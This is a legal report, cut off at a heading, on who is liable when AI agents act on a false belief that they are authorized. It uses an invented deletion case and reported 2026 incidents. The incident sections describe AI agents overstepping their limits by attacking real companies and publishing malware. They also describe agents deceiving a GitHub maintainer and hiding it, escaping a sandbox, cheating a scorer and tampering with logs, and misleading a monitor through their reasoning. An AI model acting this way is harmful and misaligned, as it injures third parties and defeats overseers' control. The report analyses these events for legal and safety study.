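# Legal responsibility when an AI agent acts on a mistaken belief that it is authorized

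## What does it mean for an AI agent to believe wrongly that it is authorized?

An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or online accounts. It can use them to break into a computer, delete data or publish harmful code while treating the act as permitted. Lawyers have not settled who is legally responsible for the harm when the agent is mistaken. The answer depends on the criminal law of mistake, the rules for civil claims, and computer-misuse statutes, which use permission, or "authorization", to distinguish ordinary use of a computer from hacking.

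The problem can arise in routine work, as this invented case shows. A company sells record-keeping software to small businesses and runs an agent on its own databases. An engineer at the company tells the agent to clear out "our test accounts". The agent searches for accounts with "test" in the name, finds 41 and deletes them all. Staff had created 40 of them to try out new features. The other belonged to Brackett Well Test, a firm that samples drinking water for rural households, and deleting it erased six years of laboratory results.

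The company that trained the model is the developer. Whoever designed or ran tests of the model is an evaluator, which may be the developer, a contractor or a government institute. Suppose that a contractor tested this model on mock databases before its release. The software company is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work in its own business or offers it to customers. The engineer, who gave the agent this task, is the user, and Brackett is the victim. The roles can overlap. A developer that tests its own model is also the evaluator, and since it sets the agent running, it looks much like a deployer and a user too. There can also be more parties than these. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law-reform body for England and Wales, lists separate steps for collecting data, training the model, fine-tuning it for a specific job, building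 the software around it, testing, release and monitoring. A different company may carry out each step, possibly in a different country.

### Three kinds of mistake

The agent may be wrong about the world. If it mistook the live database for the staging copy, a duplicate on which engineers test changes, it would have taken Brackett's results for placeholder data that it could delete without harming anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's AI models, published malicious code on a public software registry during a 2026 test while writing that the registry was part of a simulation.

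The agent may instead be wrong about scope, the set of systems and actions that a test or task permits. Here the agent knows that the database is live and the water results are genuine, but still counts Brackett among "our test accounts" because of the name. Another Claude model, Opus 4.7, made a similar mistake in the same series of tests. Anthropic found in a later assessment that the model recognised that a company was real, but assumed it was a permitted target because it was reachable and shared a name with the exercise's fictional target.

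An agent may also be wrong about whose permission counts. Suppose the engineer explicitly tells the agent to delete Brackett's account because Brackett is behind on its bills, and the agent does so, although the contract leaves that decision to Brackett. The agent has the facts about the computers right, but it wrongly treats the engineer's permission as enough. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, describes a real dispute of this kind, *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, entered customers' password-protected accounts with credentials the customers had volunteered, and continued to do so after Amazon had expressly revoked its permission. More information about the computers would not settle whether a customer's permission is enough when the site owner has refused.

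Lawyers call a false belief about the world a mistake of fact. They call a false belief about what the law permits, or whose permission it requires, a mistake of law, and courts have traditionally excused mistakes of fact far more readily. A mistake about scope usually counts as factual, since what the engineer meant by "our test accounts" is a fact about the engineer. It becomes more like a mistake of law when the scope depends on how to read a contract or a statute. One mistake can also lead to another. In its first account of the 2026 tests, Anthropic attributed the intrusions to a false belief that everything the models could reach was in scope, and traced that belief to a prompt that wrongly stated that they had no internet access.

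An agent that knows it is overstepping is a different case. Suppose the agent had noted that Brackett was a paying customer outside the instruction, but deleted the account anyway because its task counted as finished only when no account matched "test". A false belief would not have caused the harm. Alston & Bird use the phrase "go rogue" both for an agent that misinterprets its instructions and for one that ignores its guardrails, with or without malice. That usage is sensible for a security team, which has to stop both, but too coarse for working out liability.

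### What "belief" means for a model

In this report, an agent's belief is the representation that best explains what it wrote and did. If the agent mistook the live database for the staging copy, we would expect it to see no need for a backup, dismiss a customer's name as made up, and stop on seeing proof that the database was live. The more closely its conduct fits this pattern, the stronger the grounds for ascribing the belief to it. Juries similarly infer what people believed from what they said and did, because they cannot observe people's beliefs directly either.

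This usage leaves open whether models have minds. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also leaves this open when he describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense as the behaviour of something that holds the belief. A court could decide Brackett's case without settling whether the system also has a real belief, in whatever sense humans do.

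An investigator has to infer belief in this sense, and the agent's own words are only part of the evidence. Those words are preserved in the reasoning transcript, the written record of a model's intermediate reasoning and actions during a run. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real systems because they took them for simulated ones, but later conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said. Its researchers had edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the signs of a real system harder to miss, then run the model again from that point. The model wrote more often that its target might be real, but continued at much the same rate. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet made it abandon its approach. Because the model's stated belief could weaken without changing its conduct,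 that belief does not explain the conduct very well, although the last result suggests that it explains some of it.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that claims about a model's internal beliefs and goals are difficult to establish at best, and that for current language models there may be no single right answer. Their subject is deception, but the difficulty applies to mistaken beliefs too. They describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or may have learned that whining opens doors. One way to tell is to watch what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Likewise, the agent that deleted Brackett's account may have held a false belief about Brackett, or may just have had a habit of deleting whatever matched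 a search. Running the task again with the account marked as a paying customer's would help to show which.

Role-play also makes it harder to tell what a model believes. Smith and colleagues doubt whether a model that deceives while playing a deceptive character is really deceiving anyone, and they find that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes. Security tests often give the model a fictional role. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking test in which the participant must break into a mock system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the model may start out as an employee of an invented firm. When such a model writes that everything around it is simulated, it could be reporting its best guess, repeating the prompt or staying in character.

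### Crimes, civil wrongs and the ladder of mental states

The same deletion can be a crime, a civil wrong, both or neither. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and seeks punishment. In a civil case, the victim sues, usually for money, and need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. The main US federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), creates criminal offences and also lets a victim sue if the loss or damage meets certain thresholds.

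A crime generally requires both a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a culpable state of mind (*mens rea*), according to the legal-analysis site Just Security. States of mind range from less to more culpable, and the engineer's could fall anywhere in that range.

The most culpable state of mind is intent, which she would have if she wanted Brackett's records gone. She would act with knowledge if she had no wish to hurt Brackett but was practically certain that the command would delete its account. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. She would be reckless if she had seen the agent select live accounts by mistake before, realised that it could happen again, and ran the command without a good reason for taking the risk. Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take, whether or not one saw the risk. She would be negligent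 if it never occurred to her that a customer might have "test" in its name, because a careful engineer would have read the list first.

The difference between recklessness and negligence matters a great deal for agents because it depends on whether somebody actually noticed the danger. Choosing not to look does not always protect a defendant. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, which Alston & Bird illustrate with the US Supreme Court's 2011 *Global-Tech* decision, a court can treat a defendant as knowing a fact that it deliberately avoided confirming. A deployer that never reads its agent's logs because it suspects what they contain risks being treated as if it knew.

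Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm regardless of their state of mind or how much care they took. In ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares AI companies to a tiger's owner. He says an owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, intended or not, because the owner knew what it could do. Nelson faults the owner for leaving the cage unlocked, so his argument is about negligence or, given what the owner knew, recklessness. Common-law courts have traditionally gone further and held tiger keepers liable even when the cage was securely locked. Anyone who uses the comparison has to say which rule they want for AI agents.

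The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that publishes non-binding statements on new technology, considers negligence the usual basis for civil claims over AI harms in English law. Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* summarises the taskforce's draft, which names two ways a defendant can be liable without being at fault. A producer can be liable for physical harm from a defective product, and an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence (vicarious liability). Lost laboratory results are hardly physical harm, so Brackett's best claim might well rest on its contract with the software company.

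### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

Each rung of the ladder describes a defendant's state of mind, and an AI agent cannot be a defendant. A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name, which includes humans and companies but not AI systems. The Law Commission observes that nobody can therefore sue or prosecute an AI system, and anyone who seeks redress must find a human or a company to hold accountable. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK taskforce started from the same premise in its final statement of July 2026.

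Several US states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In April 2026 Tennessee passed an act that excludes artificial intelligence, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, and its sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting the blame for accidents onto their AI. Tony Rost, who wrote the article in The Regulatory Review, shares that concern but objects that such laws are permanent, because none has an expiry date or any mechanism for scientific review.

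The rule also has a practical basis. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that punishment works on people because they have bodies and feelings, and a model has nothing comparable for a fine or prison sentence to act on. The paper also notes a possible way around the rule. Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that existing US company statutes already let an operating agreement give legal effect to an algorithm's outputs, so software could in practice direct a company. Even then, the company would be the defendant in court. Lynn LoPucki replied to Bayern in 2018 that such entities could operate beyond the effective reach of regulators.

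An agent's false belief that it is authorized does not by itself make anyone liable or excuse anyone. It matters only if it bears on some person's act, knowledge or care. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, on the Oxford Law Blogs (2024), warned that where liability depends on intention, people might escape it by using AI agents, which lack human-like intentions, to act for them. They would apply legal standards to the people and companies that design, deploy and use the technology. The Law Commission uses the term "liability gaps" for harms for which nobody is liable. It cautions that plenty of harm done by humans also leads to no liability, so a gap needs closing only if it defeats the purposes for which courts impose liability.

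Most of the legal consequences of a deletion like Brackett's depend on three questions, the first of which is whose act it was. *Acting with AI* (2026) treats this as a choice between the human who issued the instruction and the developer who built the capability. It proposes that courts use the interaction log to find where the work departed from what the human had authorized. If the engineer used the agent much as she would have used a script, the deletion looks like her act. The case for calling it hers weakens the further the agent strayed from anything she could have expected.

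The Law Commission says the mental state that counts is the relevant person's, never the AI system's. It imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors unsupervised and has learned to make false statements because they increase sales. The investors lose money as a result, but there may be no crime, because the offence requires someone to make a false statement knowingly or recklessly and no employee has read the messages.

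Whether the mistake must be reasonable depends on the claim. An honest but unreasonable belief can defeat a charge that requires knowledge, but it is no defense to a negligence claim, which alleges carelessness. When the mistake is an AI agent's, it is also unclear what standard of care applies. A court could compare the agent's reading of "our test accounts" with that of a careful engineer, or with that of a careful agent, which could have opened all 41 accounts in seconds before deleting any.

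## What happened in 2026 when agents under test reached real systems?

Brackett's lost records are invented, but in 2026 AI agents taking hacking tests did break into real companies' computers. Several wrote during the break-ins that the targets were part of an exercise. Most of what is known about the intrusions comes from the organisations that built the models or ran the tests, which are also the ones a victim would be most likely to sue. Anthropic, one of these organisations, substantially revised its account within six weeks.

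### A test that was supposed to be offline

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had got out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and announced on 30 July that it had found three intrusions across six runs. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic had missed a fourth intrusion, from January, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts for an outside reviewer. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

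In all seven runs, the model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise built by Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models for security risks. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but the model did have access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed the open connection until Anthropic's review. Anthropic had also left out the filters that block hacking in its released products, as testers usually do to measure everything a model can do.

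Anthropic and Irregular describe the instructions differently. Anthropic says no prompt stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* deals mainly with the scenario that misled Opus 4.7. The contractor says the instructions in that scenario gave the target's name and its addresses on Irregular's own network. Both accounts can be true, because giving a model its target's address doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere. But blame depends on what the addresses were for. The model exceeded its limits if they defined the scope of the exercise, but if they only helped it find the target, no one had set any limits.

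Irregular believed it had invented the target company, but its checks missed a little-known real domain with the same name. Models from a few of its customers attacked that domain. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns in, which made them hard to spot.

Irregular does not name the customers, and it is unclear whether Meta is one of them. The cybersecurity newsletter Risky Bulletin names Meta in the headline of an item, *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*. That is too little information to apply any legal rule, because responsibility would depend on what Meta's model was doing and who set up its test.

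### What the Claude models did

Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run, which Anthropic examined most closely, the model spent most of its time failing to break into the mock company and then came across the real one. It wrote that the site was real and had 433 real users, but kept going. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user account. Across the four runs, it reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data.

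Researchers stopped the recorded run at various points and questioned the model to find out what it had believed. In 89% of its answers it said the company was real, and in 75% it said it was authorized to get in. When they asked who had authorized it, it conceded every time that it had no authorization for a real company's live system.

The researchers also changed what the model saw and let it continue. Proof that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. When a banner said that access was not permitted, the model accessed the site in 23% of re-runs, down from 69%, and in nearly all of those it only read things. A firmer note from the operator stopped it completely. The model therefore seems to have relied on the supposed permission, but it had hardly examined whether that permission was real. In re-runs of key moments, its reasoning raised the question of ownership or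 authorization 1.5% of the time.

Mythos 5 dismissed nearly all of the extensive evidence that its surroundings were real. It reached the real internet after about 30 of its nearly 1,900 actions. It soon decided to publish its malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, so that the fictional company might install it. It wrote that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because it did not recognise the security certificates, which were genuine, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

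Mythos 5 took more than a thousand further actions to get the package published, and during that time it tried to find money to pay for a phone number. The package stayed up for less than an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Anthropic believes all of them were run by security firms that deliberately try out new packages. One firm's scanner leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that firm's live database.

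Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the run separately to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said it was dealing with real systems at about 1% of its steps. So it was able to recognize output from real systems, but something about being in the middle of the task interfered.

Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in as many as 88% of its answers to researchers' questions. By the time it published the package, that figure was close to zero. This shift from doubt to certainty makes it harder to call the model's conduct mere carelessness. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity for signs that it doubted what it was writing, and found some, but considers them weak.

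A plain instruction about scope would probably have helped, but only briefly. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it.

The unreleased research model did stop, but late. Its mock target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model found the internet while searching for it. Unlike Mythos 5, it ran many tests to check whether what it had found was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, scanned roughly 9,000 targets, and assumed that neighbouring machines on the network had been set up for other contestants. It broke into one of them, then recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended the attack.

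Anthropic's later experiments suggest it was too optimistic in July, when it presented this as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better. When researchers re-ran the model from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When they told it that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Much of its persistence seems to have come from the test not offering that option.

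The January incident shows the same fault more clearly. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target, determined that the task had become impossible and tried to abort, but a bug in Anthropic's testing software kept the command from working. The model tried to abort seven more times. Between attempts, it got into a third party's machine, took administrator control and read one person's personal information. Its recorded reasoning contains nothing about whether it was authorized to do so.

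In July, Anthropic described these events as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and said the models' belief that they were in a simulation was "arguably" reasonable. In September, it found two faults in the models themselves, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could do harm, which is looser than the legal meaning.

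Anthropic's disclosures about how it trained Mythos 5 may matter more in court. It trained two versions, only one of them on tasks designed to teach the model where to stop, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other version, which employees found much more usable. It now says that leaving out those tasks was a mistake and probably made the model behave worse.

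Anthropic also rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably inflated because the automated tester was trying to provoke such behaviour. Even so, a developer running a similar test today would struggle to argue that this kind of conduct was unforeseeable.

### The open connection at the UK AI Security Institute

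The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work in the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of seven models on two mock networks. AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test, spread across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

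In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several online identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. Mythos 5 also emailed malware to two people, according to Risky Bulletin, and one agent left public notes that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on alert humans.

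AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. It says it was not clear that models needed these instructions after alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. It also concedes that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgment. In a negligence claim, those admissions might matter more than what the agents believed, because they concern what AISI could have foreseen.

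In August, AISI reported a "mixed picture" of the agents' beliefs. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. An agent that oversteps for that reason is mistaken about the challenge, but it may fully understand what it is permitted to do. Agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation. The concealment is also hard to interpret. Editing old posts suggests a guilty mind if the maintainer is a real person, but an agent that thought the maintainer was a scripted character might do the same in order to win.

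In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the test in simulation. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. The second result does more to undermine any account based on honest mistake, because the model could give the right answer and attacked anyway. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models.

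An agent's invalid reasons can also mislead whoever is supervising it. When Anthropic tried one of its monitoring systems on the PyPI run, the system flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. In a post accompanying the October study, AISI (2026) says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

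### The escape at OpenAI

The OpenAI case is mainly useful as a contrast. The victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In a disclosure reprinted in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the entire intrusion and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials.

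The agents belonged to OpenAI and had been working in a test environment meant to be isolated. According to Anthropic's summary of OpenAI's disclosure, the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Nobody had left a connection open for them. An agent that has to break through a barrier has fairly clear evidence that someone meant to keep it in.

The agents' next actions make it even harder to find that they mistakenly believed they had permission. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined the case at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

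Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat that worked throughout the test, a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. They then spent days working together on ways to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. An agent that thought all this was allowed would have had little reason to tamper with the logs. At least one agent declined to take part because it judged another agent's activity malicious. The agents therefore did not all see their situation the same way, so a court could not assign one belief to the whole group.

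The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Early accounts had wrongly put the number of attackers at one or two. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release.

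iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) carried a report, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI did not notice the attack for a week. If that is right, OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack while it was happening. A charge that requires knowledge would then be hard to bring, but a claim that someone should have been watching would be easier.

Anthropic later simulated a simplified version of the attack. None of the eight production models tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more likely to cheat on tasks did in 38% of runs. The simulation was much easier than the original, so the results are weak evidence about OpenAI's models, but they are consistent with the investigators' view that the agents were pursuing a score.

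### Who has checked these accounts?

The OpenAI investigation provides the most independent evidence on any of the intrusions, although OpenAI controlled the access. The investigators planned a two-day visit but spent six days there in total, because OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clarify how it had constructed the datasets they were using and then to give them a fuller set of transcripts (METR, 2026). Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it.

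Anthropic signed an agreement with METR covering its own four incidents, which ran for an initial eight weeks. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the intrusions and interview employees, who are free to share confidential information. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would have the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's staff.

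*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review that appeared on 20 October, assessed one section of a company document from August. It is not the result of the investigation mentioned above. It used only that document, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. AISI also said in August that it intended to have METR review its incident, and that the two were still working out the scope.

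Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI run. In July it withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. A victim who sued could ask the court to order Anthropic to release those transcripts, and would have good reason to, because Anthropic's interpretation of its transcripts changed so much between July and September.

The table compares the incidents on the facts most likely to affect liability.

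| Incident | Who controlled the set-up | Instructions and internet access | What the agent appeared to believe | What it did | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Anthropic ran the model; Irregular built the test | "No internet access"; connection open by mistake | The company was real but part of the exercise | Carried on after recognising a real company | Access to several hundred rows of live data; loss of a user account |
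| Mythos 5 (PyPI) | Anthropic and Irregular | Same | Everything was simulated, after early doubts | Published a malicious package | Package ran on 15 systems; intrusion into one security firm's database |
| Research model | Anthropic and Irregular | Same | It was in a replica of the internet | Stopped on recognising a real company | Intrusion into one company's system |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Anthropic and Irregular | Same; the command to abort did not work | The machines were part of the exercise | Tried to quit eight times, but also broke in | Intrusion into a third party's system; exposure of one person's data |
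| AISI (10 runs, mostly Mythos 5) | AISI | Connection open on purpose; no explicit ban on such conduct | Mixed evidence | Tried to plant malicious code and deceive real people | None found |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI | Isolated environment, from which the agents broke out | Little sign of a belief in permission | About 700 agents attacked over six days | Access to internal datasets and credentials |

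## When does a mistake excuse a person accused of a crime?

The agents in these tests wrote that their targets were fake, in scope or open to them. Human defendants have given courts similar explanations for centuries, and courts judge those explanations by rules from cases about scrap metal, guns and painkillers.

Under section 2.04 of the Model Penal Code, a mistake is a defense if it negates the mental state that the offense requires, as the treatise chapter *§ 12.04. Model Penal Code* explains. The prosecution has to prove a mental state for each material element of the crime, such as "property of another" or "without permission". If the defendant lacked that mental state because of a false belief, the prosecution has not proved its case. The Code is a template that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962. Many states have borrowed from it,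 and federal courts often cite it, though Congress never enacted it.

Suppose the engineer at the software company had deleted Brackett's account by hand because she mistook it for one of the company's test accounts. Whether she has a defense depends on the mental state the offense requires about whose data it was.

| Mental state required | Mistake that defeats the charge | The engineer's position |
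|---|---|---|
| Intent or knowledge | Any honest mistake, reasonable or not | Not guilty if she really took it for a test account, even if one look would have corrected her |
| Recklessness | An honest mistake, unless she consciously disregarded the risk of being wrong | Guilty if she thought "this might be a customer" and deleted it anyway without good reason |
| Negligence | Only a reasonable mistake | Guilty if her failure to check fell far enough below what a careful engineer would do |
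| None (strict liability) | No mistake | Guilty |

The first row follows from the meaning of knowledge, because nobody can know that an account belongs to a customer while sincerely believing that it doesn't, even if the belief is unreasonable. Recklessness is less clear-cut because belief and doubt can coexist. The engineer may think it is probably a test account but still be aware of a real chance that it isn't, and she can be convicted because of that awareness. For negligence, the Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care, which is more than a civil claim requires.

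The *New Jersey Statutes* depart from the Code by allowing the defense only if the defendant "reasonably arrived at the conclusion underlying the mistake". Under a literal reading, a person could be convicted of a crime that requires knowledge without having that knowledge. New Jersey's highest court considered the provision in *State of New Jersey v. Ronald Sexton*, in which a teenager who had shot and killed a friend said he thought the gun was unloaded. The court observed that under the Code a mistake need not be reasonable unless the legislature has set a minimal mental state for the crime, and that most states require the prosecution to disprove the mistake beyond reasonable doubt.

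A mistake is also only a partial defence for someone who thought she was committing a different crime. New Jersey reduces the offence to the one she would have committed had she been right. If the engineer believed she was maliciously wiping a colleague's files, she could not avoid liability entirely by pointing out that the files were Brackett's.

### Bomb casings, a rifle and a student visa

The leading federal case concerned a scrap dealer who took used bomb casings from an Air Force bombing range. The Sixth Circuit's *Morissette v. United States* (1951) describes how he had gone there to hunt deer, got none, and decided to make money from the trip by driving off with about three tons of casings, without asking the base commander. He flattened them and sold them at a profit of $84, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Morissette v. United States*. Prosecutors charged him with knowingly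 converting government property, which means treating it as his own. Morissette replied that he honestly thought the Air Force had abandoned the casings, which had been rusting there for years. The trial judge told the jury that the question on intent was whether he had meant to take them.

The Supreme Court threw out Morissette's conviction. Justice Jackson (1952), in *Morissette v. United States*, reasoned that a man who truly believes property is abandoned does not knowingly convert it. A jury might have disbelieved Morissette because he had asked nobody's permission and had an obvious motive to claim he thought the casings were abandoned, or it might have believed him because he took them openly and admitted everything. The judge's instruction had prevented the jury from considering whether he held that belief.

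Unlike Morissette's statute, which contained the word "knowingly", the one in *Staples v. United States* (1994) named no mental state. Federal agents had found a rifle in Harold Staples's home with parts altered so that it could fire automatically, which made it a machine gun that he had to register. Staples said it had never fired that way while he owned it. The government relied on cases about "public welfare" offences, regulatory crimes such as shipping mislabelled drugs, for which courts sometimes convict without proof of a guilty mind. The Court refused to extend those cases to a crime carrying up to ten years in prison. Many people own guns lawfully, so prosecutors had to prove that Staples knew his rifle could fire automatically, but not that he knew about the registration law.

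*Rehaif v. United States* (2019) concerned a defendant's knowledge of his own legal status. Hamid Rehaif came to the United States on a student visa, stayed after his university dismissed him, and later went shooting at a firing range. Federal law bars people who are in the country unlawfully from possessing guns, and punishes those who "knowingly" break that rule. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove Rehaif knew he belonged to the barred group, because without that knowledge his possession of a gun could be innocent.

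### *Ruan* and the mistake about being authorized

The Supreme Court case closest to the agents' mistake involves two doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, who prescribed opioids. Federal law makes it a crime to distribute controlled drugs knowingly or intentionally "except as authorized". A regulation authorizes a doctor's prescription only if it serves a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. Both doctors insisted that their prescriptions met this requirement. Ruan asked the judge to tell the jury that prosecutors must prove he knew his prescriptions were unauthorized. The judge refused and gave the jury a standard based on generally accepted medical practice. Ruan was sentenced to more than 20 years in prison and Kahn to 25.

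In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to set aside the judgments against two doctors convicted of unlawfully prescribing drugs. The six in the majority held that the statute's words "knowingly or intentionally" also apply to the lack of authorization. They reasoned that doctors routinely prescribe drugs, and society wants them to, so the lack of authorization makes a prescription criminal. They also cited the heavy penalties and the vague regulation defining an authorized prescription, and said that punishing doctors for honest errors near its edge could deter them from proper treatment. A defendant must first produce some evidence that he was authorized. The government must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he knew he was not, or intended to act without authorization.

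As a compromise, the government had proposed convicting doctors who made no objectively reasonable effort to stay within professional bounds. The majority rejected this because guilt would then depend on the mind of a hypothetical reasonable doctor instead of the defendant's. Prosecutors also warned that bad doctors would escape conviction by claiming to hold odd views about what they were allowed to prescribe. The Court answered that juries can infer knowledge from circumstances, and that the more unreasonable a claimed belief is, the more likely jurors are to conclude that the defendant knew he was not authorized.

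The Court took that idea from *Cheek v. United States* (1991), about an airline pilot who claimed to believe his wages were not taxable income. The Eleventh Circuit (2006) explained that under *Cheek*, a good-faith belief need not be reasonable, but the jury may treat an outlandish one as a cover for simple disagreement with the law.

Reasonableness is therefore evidence of honesty. A juror who thinks "no careful doctor would have believed that" still has to decide whether this doctor did. If she concludes he was foolish but sincere, or has a reasonable doubt about whether he was sincere, she must acquit. In practice she'll compare his story with what doctors are taught, what his patients looked like and what he told his staff. The more his story differs from these, the less likely she is to believe it.

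In a recent appeal, Kirsten Ball, a Virginia doctor who prescribed large quantities of oxycodone from her home office, argued that the test should be whether she had knowingly departed from her own usual practice. Judge Richardson (2026) rejected this for the Fourth Circuit in *United States of America v. Kirsten Van Steenberg Ball*. He held that the profession's standards set the limits of authorization, regardless of a doctor's habits, and that her state of mind matters only to whether she knew she had crossed those limits. Richardson allowed that a jury might believe a doctor held some unreasonable views about prescribing, but thought it unlikely to believe that a doctor felt free to hand out drugs "like candy on a street corner".

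The difference between an honest belief and a reasonable one can decide a case. The Tenth Circuit (2023) reconsidered Kahn's convictions and vacated them because the faulty jury instructions might have affected the verdict. In another defendant's appeal, the Second Circuit also found a jury instruction wrong under *Ruan*, but it upheld the conviction because the error was harmless. When the evidence of actual knowledge is overwhelming, a jury would convict under either test.

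How far *Ruan* applies beyond drug cases is debatable. In a separate opinion reprinted by FindLaw, Justice Alito called the majority's approach a "new hybrid". He argued that authorization was an affirmative defense, which the defendant must prove, and that the presumption about mental states applies only to the elements of a crime. He would still have protected doctors who prescribed in good faith, even if they were careless. But he complained that the majority gave lower courts no way to tell which other defenses deserve the same treatment. That objection has less force under the CFAA, which makes lack of authorization part of the definition of its access offences.

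### When is a mistake about permission a mistake of law?

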